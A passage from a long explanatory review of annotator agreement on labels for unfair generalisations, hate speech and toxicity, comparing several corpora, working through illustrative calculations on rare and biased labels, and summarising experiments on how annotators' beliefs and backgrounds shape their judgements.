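Readers could calculate the missing alpha from the individual judgements on the corpus's download page, *The Unhealthy Comments Corpus (UCC)*, but they would have to decide how to treat annotators who saw no generalisation and so had no second question to answer. Suppose that three of five annotators think "Cyclists think the rules don't apply to them" generalises, and that two of those three call it unfair. "Unfair" then has a majority of two to one among those who answered the second question, but is outvoted three to two if the other two annotators are counted as having said "not unfair".

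The released labels suggest that the researchers did treat this question differently. Every other label in the file has a confidence of at least 0.5, the lowest possible value when confidence is the winning side's share of a two-way vote, but confidence for the unfair generalisation label goes down to 0.

The two counts give a rough idea of what a proper calculation might show. If every unfair comment also has the generalisation label, then 94 per cent of the comments that most annotators saw as generalisations were also labelled unfair. Most of the visible disagreement would then be about whether a comment generalises. For example, one comment that Gilda and colleagues reprint as a generalisation blames "the Greeks" for decades of overspending and lying about it, but an annotator who took this to mean a series of Greek governments would have answered no. However, the totals don't show how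 close the votes on fairness were, and many could have been three to two. Alpha can also be low even when annotators are nearly unanimous, because people who nearly all give the same answer would often agree by chance.

### GeniL: the same question without fairness

GeniL, the corpus that distinguishes promoting a generalisation from mentioning one, is a better test of whether people can recognise a generalisation, because its annotators did not have to consider fairness. Davani and colleagues started with pairs of a group and an attribute, such as "French" and "rude", that a language model had generated and native speakers had checked. They searched a large collection of web pages for sentences containing both words, taking at most 15 per pair. They collected just over 50,000 sentences in nine languages, including 11,422 in English.

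Three people judged each sentence. They were native speakers, except for the English sentences, which were judged by proficient speakers in India. Under their manual, a generalisation must suggest that something applies to every member of a group, but it need not be accurate. "Travelers will find Turks to be exceptionally gracious hosts" counts, but a sentence about a particular hard-drinking Russian does not. Incidental generalisations also count, as in a sentence about the spread of poverty that mentions the hard-working people of Laos. Before the main task, the researchers ran trials with 50 sentences and revised the manual wherever an ambiguity kept coming up.

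Annotators who found a generalisation then decided whether the sentence promoted it or only mentioned it. Under the manual, this depended on whether the author seemed to believe the claim. For example, the remark about gracious Turkish hosts promotes a generalisation, while a report that a politician called Turks the most diligent ethnic community in New York only mentions one. In English, 79 per cent of the generalising sentences promoted the generalisation. In Arabic and Malay, slightly more than half only mentioned it.

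Davani and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. It was 0.87 for English and 0.71 for Hindi. Spanish, Malay, Portuguese and French fell between 0.56 and 0.63, and Indonesian, Bengali and Arabic between 0.44 and 0.48. They give one figure per language and don't report agreement separately for the choice between promoting and mentioning.

Only 5.9 per cent of the sentences generalised, although each one contained a group and an attribute that might be associated with it. "My French friends think I am rude" contains "French" and "rude" but does not generalise about the French. A filter that flagged every such pairing would be wrong about 16 times out of 17. It would also be wrong more often about some groups than others, because the share of generalising sentences varied widely between identity terms.

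The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and scored them by PR-AUC, which summarises the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged sentences that really generalise) and recall (the share of generalising sentences that the classifier flags). Random guessing would score about 6 out of 100, because about 6% of the sentences generalise. Davani and colleagues report an overall score of 58.7, although the best overall score in their results table is 57.9. Both are far better than guessing but too low for moderation without human supervision. The best classifier reached 75.6 for French but only 17.8 for Bengali. Agreement and classifier scores were both lowest for Bengali, Arabic and Indonesian, which could mean that their labels are poorer or that generalisations are harder to recognise in those languages.

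GeniL covers only explicit generalisations within a single sentence. Davani and colleagues give an example of what this excludes, in which someone writes about meeting a French man at a station and adds, "Of course, he was rude!" The comment implies that French people are rude, but neither sentence states it.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comments

GeniL's annotators had a manual and close supervision, while the UCC's had neither. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) comes closer to showing how much this matters, because experts and crowdworkers labelled the same material. They judged whether each comment in conversations from forums that Reddit had banned inappropriately targeted a person or a group. This differs from judging whether a comment generalises, since an insult to one user counts.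 Unlike the UCC's annotators, they could read the preceding comments.

Crowdworkers labelled 498 conversations, and the three authors, acting as experts, labelled 39 of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people beyond chance, averaged 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.36 between pairs of crowdworkers. Crowdworkers did better as a group than individually, with a kappa of 0.58 between their majority verdicts and the experts' combined verdicts.

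The experts still disagreed fairly often, which their figure doesn't show. In the comparisons between individual experts, which cover 248 comments, each pair gave the same answer on about four comments in five. The experts had written the guidelines together and discussed them over several rounds, so their advantage over the crowd may owe as much to those discussions as to expertise.

Barbarestani and colleagues also examined the comments that divided the experts. Some contained too little context or could be read as sarcastic. For others, the disagreement was over the word "inappropriately". One comment said that a remark by Hillary Clinton was no spontaneous slip. The experts could agree that the comment was about Clinton and still disagree about whether there was anything wrong with it. This fits the conclusion that people agree on what a comment is about but disagree over whether it is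 objectionable, but the researchers do not say how many of the disputes were of this kind.

When two experts agreed that a comment targeted someone, they usually also agreed on the type of target. Kappa was 0.92 for age and 0.73 for race, ethnicity or nationality. For political affiliation it was 0.62 among the experts and 0.50 among the crowdworkers. It was only 0.11 for the experts' catch-all category, which included people's social beliefs, bodies and economic position. A question about "a specific group of people", like the UCC's, covers all such groups but gives annotators no list of them.

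The study also tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022 that the researchers call ChatGPT. Its kappa with the experts' combined labels was 0.40. It labelled 75 per cent of the comments as targeting, compared with 55 per cent for the experts, and it often misread jokes. The model is obsolete, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Sentences selected or written for the purpose

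Agreement is highest on material that researchers had already sorted. In *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025) selected 100 sentences expressing a stereotype about gender or race from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of stereotypes that crowdworkers had written on request. Two annotators followed step-by-step instructions to record each sentence's linguistic features, such as whether it referred to a whole group, part of a group or an individual, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.96.

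The annotators did not have to find the generalisations among ordinary comments, and the researchers deliberately chose features that required as little interpretation as possible, so they left out irony. Even so, the result shows that people can agree closely on the grammatical features of a generalisation when they know what to look for.

Görge and colleagues also checked whether these linguistic features predict how stereotypical a sentence seems. Another researcher had already asked people to rank the CrowS-Pairs sentences by how strongly they stereotype. A simple statistical model based on the features reproduced only part of that ranking, perhaps because people also respond to what the sentence claims. The most influential feature was how generally the sentence referred to the group. A sentence about all women tends to seem more stereotypical than one about a particular woman.

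The StereoDetect dataset illustrates how careful selection can remove disagreement before anyone sees the finished data. In *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025) describe rewriting sentences from an older dataset by hand and using the language model GPT-4o to reverse 272 stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. Three annotators checked whether each new sentence was an opposite generalisation, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87. They reached 0.91 when checking whether factual sentences from Wikipedia, and false versions of them by GPT-4o, were neutral.

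Both figures measure how well people can confirm a label that the researchers already expected. The annotators were master's students whom the researchers had trained one to one. The researchers then removed disputed sentences, keeping a reversed stereotype only if two annotators approved it and a neutral sentence only if all three did. Neither kappa covers the rewritten stereotypes, so the paper does not show how well people agree on whether a sentence is a stereotype.

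The neutral sentences could make a model less likely to penalise a comment just for naming a group. Shejole and Bhattacharyya found that earlier datasets lacked such harmless sentences, such as a statement about what bartenders earn. The best model they trained on StereoDetect identified stereotypes with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1 (F1 combines precision and recall). The test sentences were as tidy as the training sentences, and newspaper comments would probably be much harder to classify.

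Social Bias Frames, a large corpus by Sap and colleagues, takes the opposite approach to stereotypes from GeniL. Görge and colleagues describe it as a way of recording what statements imply about people. Under such a scheme, annotators could record that the remark about the rude man at the station implies that French people are rude. Agreement on such implications measures something different again, because annotators have to supply a claim the writer left unstated.

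### What could explain the gap

The table puts the agreement figures side by side.

| Source | What people judged | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | Whether a newspaper comment generalises | Crowdworkers | Alpha 0.35 |
| Davani and colleagues | Whether a sentence from the web generalises | Supervised annotators with a manual | Fleiss' kappa 0.44 to 0.87 |
| Barbarestani and colleagues | Whether a Reddit comment inappropriately targets someone | Crowdworkers; the three authors | Cohen's kappa 0.36; 0.58 |
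| Görge and colleagues | The linguistic features of known stereotypes | Two instructed annotators | Cohen's kappa 0.96 |
| Shejole and Bhattacharyya | Whether a prepared sentence is of the intended kind | Three trained students | Fleiss' kappa 0.87 and 0.91 |

The gap between GeniL's 0.87 for English and the UCC's 0.35 is not good evidence that the word "unfair" lowers agreement. Both figures probably measure agreement about whether a text generalises. GeniL's English score is also exceptional. Its Arabic annotators used the same definition, with no question about fairness, and scored 0.44, which is closer to the UCC's score than to the English one.

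Sampling is one plausible cause of the gap. GeniL's annotators knew from their manual that every sentence contained a possible identity term, such as "French" or "Iranian". The UCC's annotators had no such help, and most of the comments they labelled were replies to something they could not see. A comment like "They never learn, do they?" might be about bankers, voters or a hockey team. The rarity of generalisations also affects scores like these, but it can hardly be the whole explanation, since annotators still reached a kappa of 0.71 on GeniL's Hindi sentences, only 1.9 per cent of which generalised.

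Training probably matters too. In the Reddit study, the experts agreed more than the crowdworkers did, even though everyone had the same sentences, context and question. Yet Price and colleagues found that fuller definitions did not help their annotators, and GeniL's manual did not bring agreement in every language up to the level of English. Perhaps a long definition helps only people with the time and supervision to apply it, which crowdworkers answering eight questions in 12 seconds do not have.

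The remaining possible explanation is the wording. If the UCC's annotators had counted flattering and neutral generalisations, as GeniL's did, many comments, such as "Nurses are patient people", should have the generalisation label without the unfair one. The two counts differ by only 54 comments. This may be because newspaper readers rarely make kind generalisations. But the annotators knew that the next question was about unfairness, and their instructions mentioned "gross generalisations", so they may also have noticed only the generalisations that bothered them. In that case, disagreement about fairness could also have lowered agreement on whether a comment generalises.

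These corpora cannot separate the possibilities because they differ in material, annotators and wording at once. The Reddit study held the material and wording constant but did not cover generalisations. Researchers could separate the possibilities by giving the same newspaper comments to trained and untrained annotators, and asking half of each group only whether the comment generalises. Meanwhile, they could use the UCC's individual judgements to measure how often two people who both saw a generalisation in a comment disagreed about its fairness.

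## Calculation: what a rare and disputed label does to training data

These agreement figures do not show how many of the final labels are wrong, because nobody has a list of the right answers. The calculation below uses an invented example in which the right answers are known. It assumes error rates for the annotators, which are not measured from any corpus, and works out their effect on the labels. Only the prevalence (the share of comments that deserve the label) is close to a real figure, the UCC's 2 per cent.

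### Ten thousand comments

Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 comments, of which 200 are unfair generalisations. Each annotator catches 70 per cent of these and wrongly marks 3 per cent of the rest. Suppose also, for now, that every comment has one right answer and that annotators err independently, so one person's mistake on a comment doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

One annotator wrongly marks 3 per cent of the 9,800 acceptable comments, or 294. The same annotator also marks 140 true cases, so only 140 of the 434 marks, or 32 per cent, are right.

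If a second annotator reads the same comments, the average result is as follows.

| | Both mark it | Only one marks it | Neither marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unfair generalisations | 98 | 84 | 18 |
| 9,800 acceptable comments | 9 | 570 | 9,221 |
| All comments | 107 | 654 | 9,239 |

The two annotators agree on 93 per cent of the comments, almost always because neither marked the comment. Each marks 4.34 per cent of comments, so two answers drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.0434 × 0.9566 = 8.3 per cent of the time. Their answers actually differ 6.54 per cent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.0654/0.0830, or about 0.21. If they wrongly marked about 1.3 per cent of acceptable comments instead of 3 per cent, alpha would be close to the UCC's 0.35.

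The label's rarity accounts for much of the low score. If a fifth of the comments were unfair generalisations, the same two annotators would agree less often, on 87 per cent of comments, but their alpha would rise to 0.52. There are more extreme cases in real studies. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 for a rating with 78.6 per cent exact agreement. *Exposía* (2026), on academic writing, explains that when marks are rare, alpha can drop below zero if a handful of them fall on different items.

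Statisticians disagree about whether kappa itself is at fault. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement as if every answer had been a random guess. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when nearly all the subjects are alike. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) follows Gwet in practice. It attributes its low kappas to prevalence and relies on raw agreement and Gwet's own measure, AC1.

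AC1 would be 0.93 for the invented comments, which overstates how reliable the labels are for training a classifier. A classifier learns to recognise unfair generalisations from the comments that people mark, and both annotators marked only 107 of the 761 comments that at least one of them marked. The low alpha correctly indicates that individual answers are unreliable here.

But alpha is a poor guide to the quality of the aggregated label. With three annotators and a majority vote, an acceptable comment gets the label only if at least two annotators wrongly apply it, which happens 0.26 per cent of the time (3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³). The majority vote labels 157 true cases and 26 acceptable comments, so 86 per cent of the positive labels are right. An alpha of 0.21 is therefore compatible with a fairly clean set of positives, if the annotators' errors are independent.

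### When annotators misread one group

Suppose annotators wrongly mark 10 per cent of acceptable comments about immigrants, perhaps because they expect hostility and read "Immigrants work long hours in this town" as a sneer. They still catch 70 per cent of unfair generalisations, which still make up 2 per cent of comments. Out of 10,000 comments about immigrants, a majority vote of three annotators would apply the label to 157 true cases and 274 acceptable comments. Only 36 per cent of the positive labels would be right.

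Comments about immigrants would also carry the label more than twice as often as other comments (4.3 per cent against 1.8), even though unfair generalisations are equally common in both groups. The word "immigrants" would therefore help to predict the label, and this bias would be in the data before anyone trains a model.

More votes would solve this problem if the errors were independent, but people often misread the same comments. Suppose that one in ten of the acceptable comments about immigrants has misleading wording, for example because it quotes a generalisation in order to reject it. Each annotator wrongly marks 73 per cent of these comments and 3 per cent of the other acceptable ones. The average error rate is still 10 per cent, but extra votes now reduce it very little.

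| Annotators per comment | Positive labels that are right, independent errors | Positive labels that are right, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 36% | 16% |
| 5 | 67% | 16% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 17% |

A majority vote among enough annotators corrects every mistake if their errors are independent, but when most annotators share a misreading, adding more of them makes the wrong label more likely to win. Alpha does not help distinguish the two cases. It would be 0.07 with independent errors and 0.51 with shared ones, so the data with the worse majority labels would look more reliable.

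Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labelling errors in a similar way in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Some errors come from difficult items that mislead several annotators in the same way, some from one annotator's lasting habits, and some from momentary lapses caused by things like fatigue. Extra votes can outweigh lapses, and also habits if they differ between annotators. More votes would not have helped with the UCC's "sarcastic" comment about women in Iran and Turkey if the extra annotators had made the same assumption as the others.

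### Too few examples of each group

To find out whether a classifier treats groups differently, researchers need enough comments about each group. If the UCC's roughly 890 unfair generalisations were spread evenly over 20 groups, each group would have about 44. Newspaper readers would complain about some groups far more than others, so some groups would have fewer.

Suppose a classifier catches 70 per cent of the 44 comments about pensioners. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 44), or about 14 percentage points, so the true detection rate could plausibly be between 56 and 84 per cent. If the classifier caught 70 per cent for pensioners and 55 per cent for cyclists, the gap could easily be due to chance. If the developer uses four fifths of the 44 comments for training, nine remain for testing and the margin grows to 30 points.

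A margin of 5 points would require about 320 positives per group. At 2 per cent prevalence, that means labelling roughly 320,000 comments for 20 groups, seven times the size of the UCC. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *HateDay*, despite a large budget. They had three people label each of 240,000 randomly chosen tweets, in 12 sets of 20,000, and found that on average 0.7 per cent were hateful. The Indian set contained 430 hateful tweets but the Kenyan set only 31, so a detection rate of 70 per cent measured on the Kenyan set would have a margin of about 16 points either way.

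Over-moderation is easier to measure because acceptable comments are plentiful. With 500 acceptable comments that mention immigrants, a false positive rate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of under 3 percentage points. A small corpus may therefore be large enough to show that a classifier flags too many harmless comments about a group, but too small to show how many attacks on that group it misses.

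### What filters bring in

To get more positives, most researchers have given annotators comments that are likely to be positive, because random samples of social media contain so little abuse. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) puts the prevalence of abuse at probably below 1 per cent and concludes that nearly all of the 63 training datasets it reviewed are radically unrepresentative.

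Suppose that 1,000 comments mention immigrants and 20 of them are unfair generalisations. A researcher searches for comments that contain "immigrants" and an unflattering word such as "lazy", and finds 40, of which 16 are unfair. Annotators then find an unfair comment in every two or three they read, instead of one in fifty. But 40 per cent of the comments that mention immigrants in this sample are unfair, compared with 2 per cent on the site. The search has left out ordinary remarks about immigrants' jobs, recipes and doctors, as well as the four unfair comments that used other words, and even perfect annotators could not correct for this.

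Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found the same effect in a widely used set of 16,165 tweets. Its creators had searched for terms likely to accompany abuse, and many of the tweets they collected were about whether women should commentate on football. Words such as "football" and "sport" therefore appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets. When Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the set and ran it on 500 random tweets containing those two words, it flagged 70 per cent of them as abusive, although at most 5 per cent were.

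The classifier had seemed good, with an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 on the original data. Removing 25 topic words lowered this to 74.7, and its scores on five other datasets ranged from 53 to 62. The scores on the other datasets could be lower partly because the sources differed or because each project defined abuse differently, but the football test doesn't have this weakness. The problem also affects identity terms. In another dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80 per cent of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts.

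A search list can also favour one community's way of speaking. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) urges researchers to check whether the words they use to find abuse are also common in the ordinary language of protected groups.

Some researchers replace the word list with an existing classifier. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes a 2020 hate speech competition whose organisers used a weak classifier to pick out potentially hateful tweets because they wanted to avoid hand-made lists. It found only about 150, or 1.25 per cent of those it scored. Annotators can correct such a filter when it picks out a harmless comment, but they never see the harmful ones it misses. In the earlier five-comment example, "Pensioners only ever vote for themselves" scored just 0.35. A filter set at 0.5 would keep it from the annotators, so the next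 classifier could not learn from it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) uses pooling, in which annotators judge the highest-ranked posts from several systems. This helps to the extent that the systems miss different posts.

Price and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling at random, but this gave them few positives. A compromise is to label a random sample for testing and an enriched one for training, so that developers can at least detect the damage from enrichment.

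### Marking a classifier against biased labels

Even a random test sample gives no protection against bias if its labels are biased. In the example of 10,000 comments about immigrants, each labelled by three annotators with shared errors, the majority labels 984 comments as unfair, but only 157 of them are. A classifier that learned to flag exactly those 984 would score perfectly against the labels while flagging 8.4 per cent of the acceptable comments about immigrants. If it copied the labels equally well for other groups, it would flag 0.26 per cent of the acceptable comments about them. The test would show a false positive rate of zero for every group.

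A classifier that flagged all 200 real cases and nothing else would score 157 catches out of 984, or 16 per cent, and 43 false alarms on this test, so a developer comparing the two classifiers would choose the biased one.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, analyse this problem in criminal justice, where risk scores are meant to predict new offences but developers test them against arrests. They reanalysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score, on the assumption that white defendants had reoffended as often as the records showed for black defendants, but that some of their offences had not led to arrest. Under most versions of this assumption, the gaps between the groups' error rates were larger than in the recorded data. The label errors there are missed positives rather than wrong marks, but with either kind of error, a score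 that looks fair against the recorded label can be unfair against the truth. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives a small artificial example in which a classifier is fair on the noisy labels but not on the true ones.

This makes the most impressive result on the UCC harder to interpret. Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, adapted Google's PaLM language model with 2,000 labelled comments and reached an AUC of 0.90 for generalisation, compared with 0.74 for BERT. The labels must therefore contain a consistent pattern and can't be mostly random slips. But Mozes and colleagues tested the model against labels from the same crowd, so some of that pattern could be misreadings that the annotators shared.

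### Bad data or several reasonable answers

The calculation so far assumes that every comment has one right answer. Many researchers reject this assumption for subjective labels. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish errors, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, from legitimate differences in judgement, which they think datasets should preserve for their own sake. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) calls it "now established" that disagreement on subjective tasks carries information. But *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that other researchers treat disagreement mainly as noise or error, and does not classify it in advance as either information or noise.

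Alpha cannot show whether annotators disagree because of mistakes or because they sincerely read comments differently. Suppose that annotators never make mistakes, but that 18 per cent of comments are open to two readings. A quarter of readers sincerely see an unfair generalisation in each of these comments. Two annotators would again agree on 93 per cent of all comments, with an alpha of 0.21, although the low score in the first example came entirely from mistakes.

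The remedy depends on which example is closer to the truth. Adding annotators improves the labels in the first example. In the second, a majority vote among three annotators marks each disputed comment as unfair about 16 per cent of the time, depending on who reads it. With more annotators, the unfair label gradually disappears, and the data no longer show that a quarter of readers objected. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns of this outcome for hate speech, where models trained and tested on aggregated labels may reproduce the majority's perspective.

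Xu and colleagues cite research on chatbot preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30 per cent of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. They concede that separating error from legitimate variation is difficult in practice. Preferences between chatbot answers are also largely a matter of taste, whereas whether a comment generalises is closer to a question of fact.

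One way to separate lapses from considered opinions is to ask people again, since only the opinions should survive a second reading. Chew and colleagues used data from four annotators who had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators assessed everyone's answers, including their own, without knowing whose they were. They were less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items than on clear ones, which suggests that many of their disagreements reflected considered opinions.

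Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits several individual truths better than a single shared one, but their results are mixed. By their criterion, variance between the people who gave the answers, and between particular pairs of annotators, should far exceed variance between items. The first was 0.02 and the second 0.23, while variance between items was 0.94. Only variance in the assessors' strictness, at 1.16, was larger than this. Chew and colleagues also caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut, so the pattern is evidence of legitimate variation but does not prove it.

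Both explanations remain plausible for the UCC. Price and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily distinguish reasonable readings from careless ones, and they do not describe having the same people judge the same comments again.

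## Experiments on annotators: who labels and what they are asked

Annotators may disagree because they differ from one another or because the task leaves room for different answers. Researchers study differences between annotators by comparing their answers with their beliefs, backgrounds and experiences. They study the task by changing the instructions or the information on the screen and seeing whether the answers change. In the experiments below, annotators labelled hate speech, offensiveness or toxicity rather than unfair generalisations, so the findings apply to the UCC only if its annotators made their judgements in a similar way.

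### What annotators think of the group

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) tested whether annotators who think poorly of a group are less likely to notice hate speech against it. (Davani also led the GeniL study.) The 857 participants were US adults, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. They first rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on eight-point scales. The ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness measured perceived warmth, and the rating for intelligence measured perceived competence. Participants then read seven posts about each group from the social network Gab and decided which were hate speech.

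Perceived warmth made no significant difference. Each extra point of perceived competence was associated with 3 per cent more hate labels on posts about that group, or about 23 per cent more from the lowest rating to the highest. If annotators who gave a group the lowest rating marked three of the seven posts about it as hateful, those who gave it the highest would mark about 3.7. An effect of this size would seldom decide a label alone, but a majority vote will not cancel it out if most annotators rate the same group low on competence.

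Participants also disagreed less with one another about groups they considered competent. Each extra point of perceived competence lowered the odds of disagreement by about 25 per cent. However, the paper's formula for disagreement counts the people with whom a participant agreed. This is presumably a slip, but if the researchers used the formula as printed, the result would be reversed.

The study's conditions probably favoured finding the effect. Davani and colleagues chose posts that had already divided trained annotators, and participants rated the groups just before labelling, so their opinions were fresh in their minds. The study also does not show that a low opinion of a group causes people to overlook attacks on it, since people who think little of immigrants' intelligence may differ from others in many other ways.

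Trained annotators showed a different pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) analysed 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained research assistants. The researchers did not know what the assistants thought of each group, so they measured how closely the group's name was associated with words for competence in ordinary written English. The assistants were less likely to label posts as hate when the groups mentioned had stronger associations, whereas the survey participants had marked more posts about groups they thought competent. The researchers suggest that trained annotators do not see high-status groups as targets of hate. A simpler explanation is that Gab's users post less hate about those groups.

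### Racial attitudes and politics

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found much stronger associations. They had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answer questions about their attitudes. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five contained swearwords, and five were in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans.

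Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. Racism ratings were also negatively correlated with the belief that offensive speech should be free (−0.47) and with conservative politics (−0.44). Participants' race mattered less, with Black participants rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59. Ratings varied enough within each group that a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant only about 58 per cent of the time. The two groups' ratings for racism did not differ significantly.

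Part of the correlation with racist beliefs is almost inevitable, because the scale measures, among other things, whether someone denies that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts played down anti-Black racism. People who agree with a post are unlikely to call it racist. Price and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking the UCC's annotators to ignore their own opinions. Sap's participants were free to use theirs, so Sap's study does not show whether such an instruction works.

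Accounts of this research often report two results together. For example, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, write that people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. The second effect is much smaller than the first. For posts in African American English, the correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation, and racist beliefs were not significantly associated with offensiveness ratings.

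Sap and colleagues also ran a study with 571 posts and 173 annotators, in which conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist. But these posts could also contain swearwords or slurs, and conservatives in the larger group had also been more offended by swearing. The annotators' own race did not significantly affect their ratings of the dialect in either study.

### Who flags more

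*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger survey, which compared people by background and experience. The researchers recruited 17,280 US residents to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan in sets of 20. They deliberately included many comments likely to divide opinion, and the five people who rated each comment disagreed to some extent on 85 per cent of them. Some comments were generalisations, such as "Kids with hoodies are going to be our future criminals", which the median rater considered slightly or moderately toxic.

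The table shows how some traits changed the odds that a person would rate a random comment as at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant. The last column converts these odds into percentages, assuming, for illustration, that the comparison group flags 30 per cent of comments.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 44% |
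| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 31% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that groups at risk of harassment flag more comments. LGBTQ+ people and young adults did flag more, and minorities flagged slightly more. But the largest difference was between very religious and non-religious people, and women flagged no more than men, so vulnerability cannot be the whole explanation. The figures for past harassment are less certain than the others because participants answered those questions after reading the comments, which may have affected what they remembered or counted as harassment.

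These odds describe reactions to comments in general, so they do not show whether gay participants were especially likely to flag comments about gay people. That would be more relevant to a label that depends on how a member of the target group feels.

### How well demographics predict a label

An average difference between groups does little to predict how one person will answer. In the table's invented example, LGBTQ+ people flag 41 comments in 100 and others flag 30, so knowing this trait alone would barely improve a guess about an annotator's answer.

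Kumar and colleagues adjusted the threshold at which Perspective's score counts as toxic, first for each demographic group and then for each person. Accuracy improved by 22 per cent with group thresholds and by 86 per cent with personal ones. Each personal threshold was based on about 20 ratings, so it can reflect chance as well as taste, and the 86 per cent figure may be too high unless the researchers tested the thresholds on other ratings. Still, the gap suggests that most of the variation in ratings is between people within the same demographic group.

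Price and colleagues cite research by Joni Salminen and colleagues, which also found that interpretations of online hate vary by country, but more by individual. In the small study by Chew and colleagues, differences in strictness between assessors were larger than differences between items. Beliefs may predict ratings better than demographics do. In the study by Sap and colleagues, racist beliefs predicted racism ratings of anti-Black posts far better than race did. But the researchers averaged each person's ratings over five posts, and an average is easier to predict than a single answer.

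A balanced panel is therefore a limited safeguard. Recruiting two cyclists and three drivers ensures that cyclists help label comments about cyclists, but both cyclists may be unusually hard to offend. To learn what cyclists as a group think, a researcher would need many more of them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, estimate that representing a population's views on each comment would take dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators.

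### Telling annotators about the author

"Typical cyclist, late again!" is friendlier from another cyclist than from an angry driver, but annotators seldom know who wrote a comment. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a clue about the writer changes the labels annotators give.

The researchers had crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets, some of which an automatic detector had classified as African American English. One group of workers saw only the tweet. A second also saw its dialect and was told to treat this as a hint about the author's race, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each condition answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the share who answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

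| What workers knew | Offensive to them | Offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the reductions were significant except the effect of dialect on how offensive workers themselves found the tweets. The tweets' wording was the same throughout, so some of the offence workers saw depended on who they imagined had written them.

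Sap and colleagues used different workers in each condition but do not say whether they assigned them at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also acknowledge that workers who knew an author was probably Black may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Since three quarters of the workers were white, the lower figures do not show that the workers' answers had moved closer to those of people who speak the dialect.

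### Asking for an opinion or giving a rule

Röttger and colleagues distinguish between descriptive and prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own opinions, so the data can show how opinions vary. Prescriptive instructions ask all annotators to apply the same rule, whether or not they agree with it. A website needs this second kind if it wants a classifier to enforce its policy.

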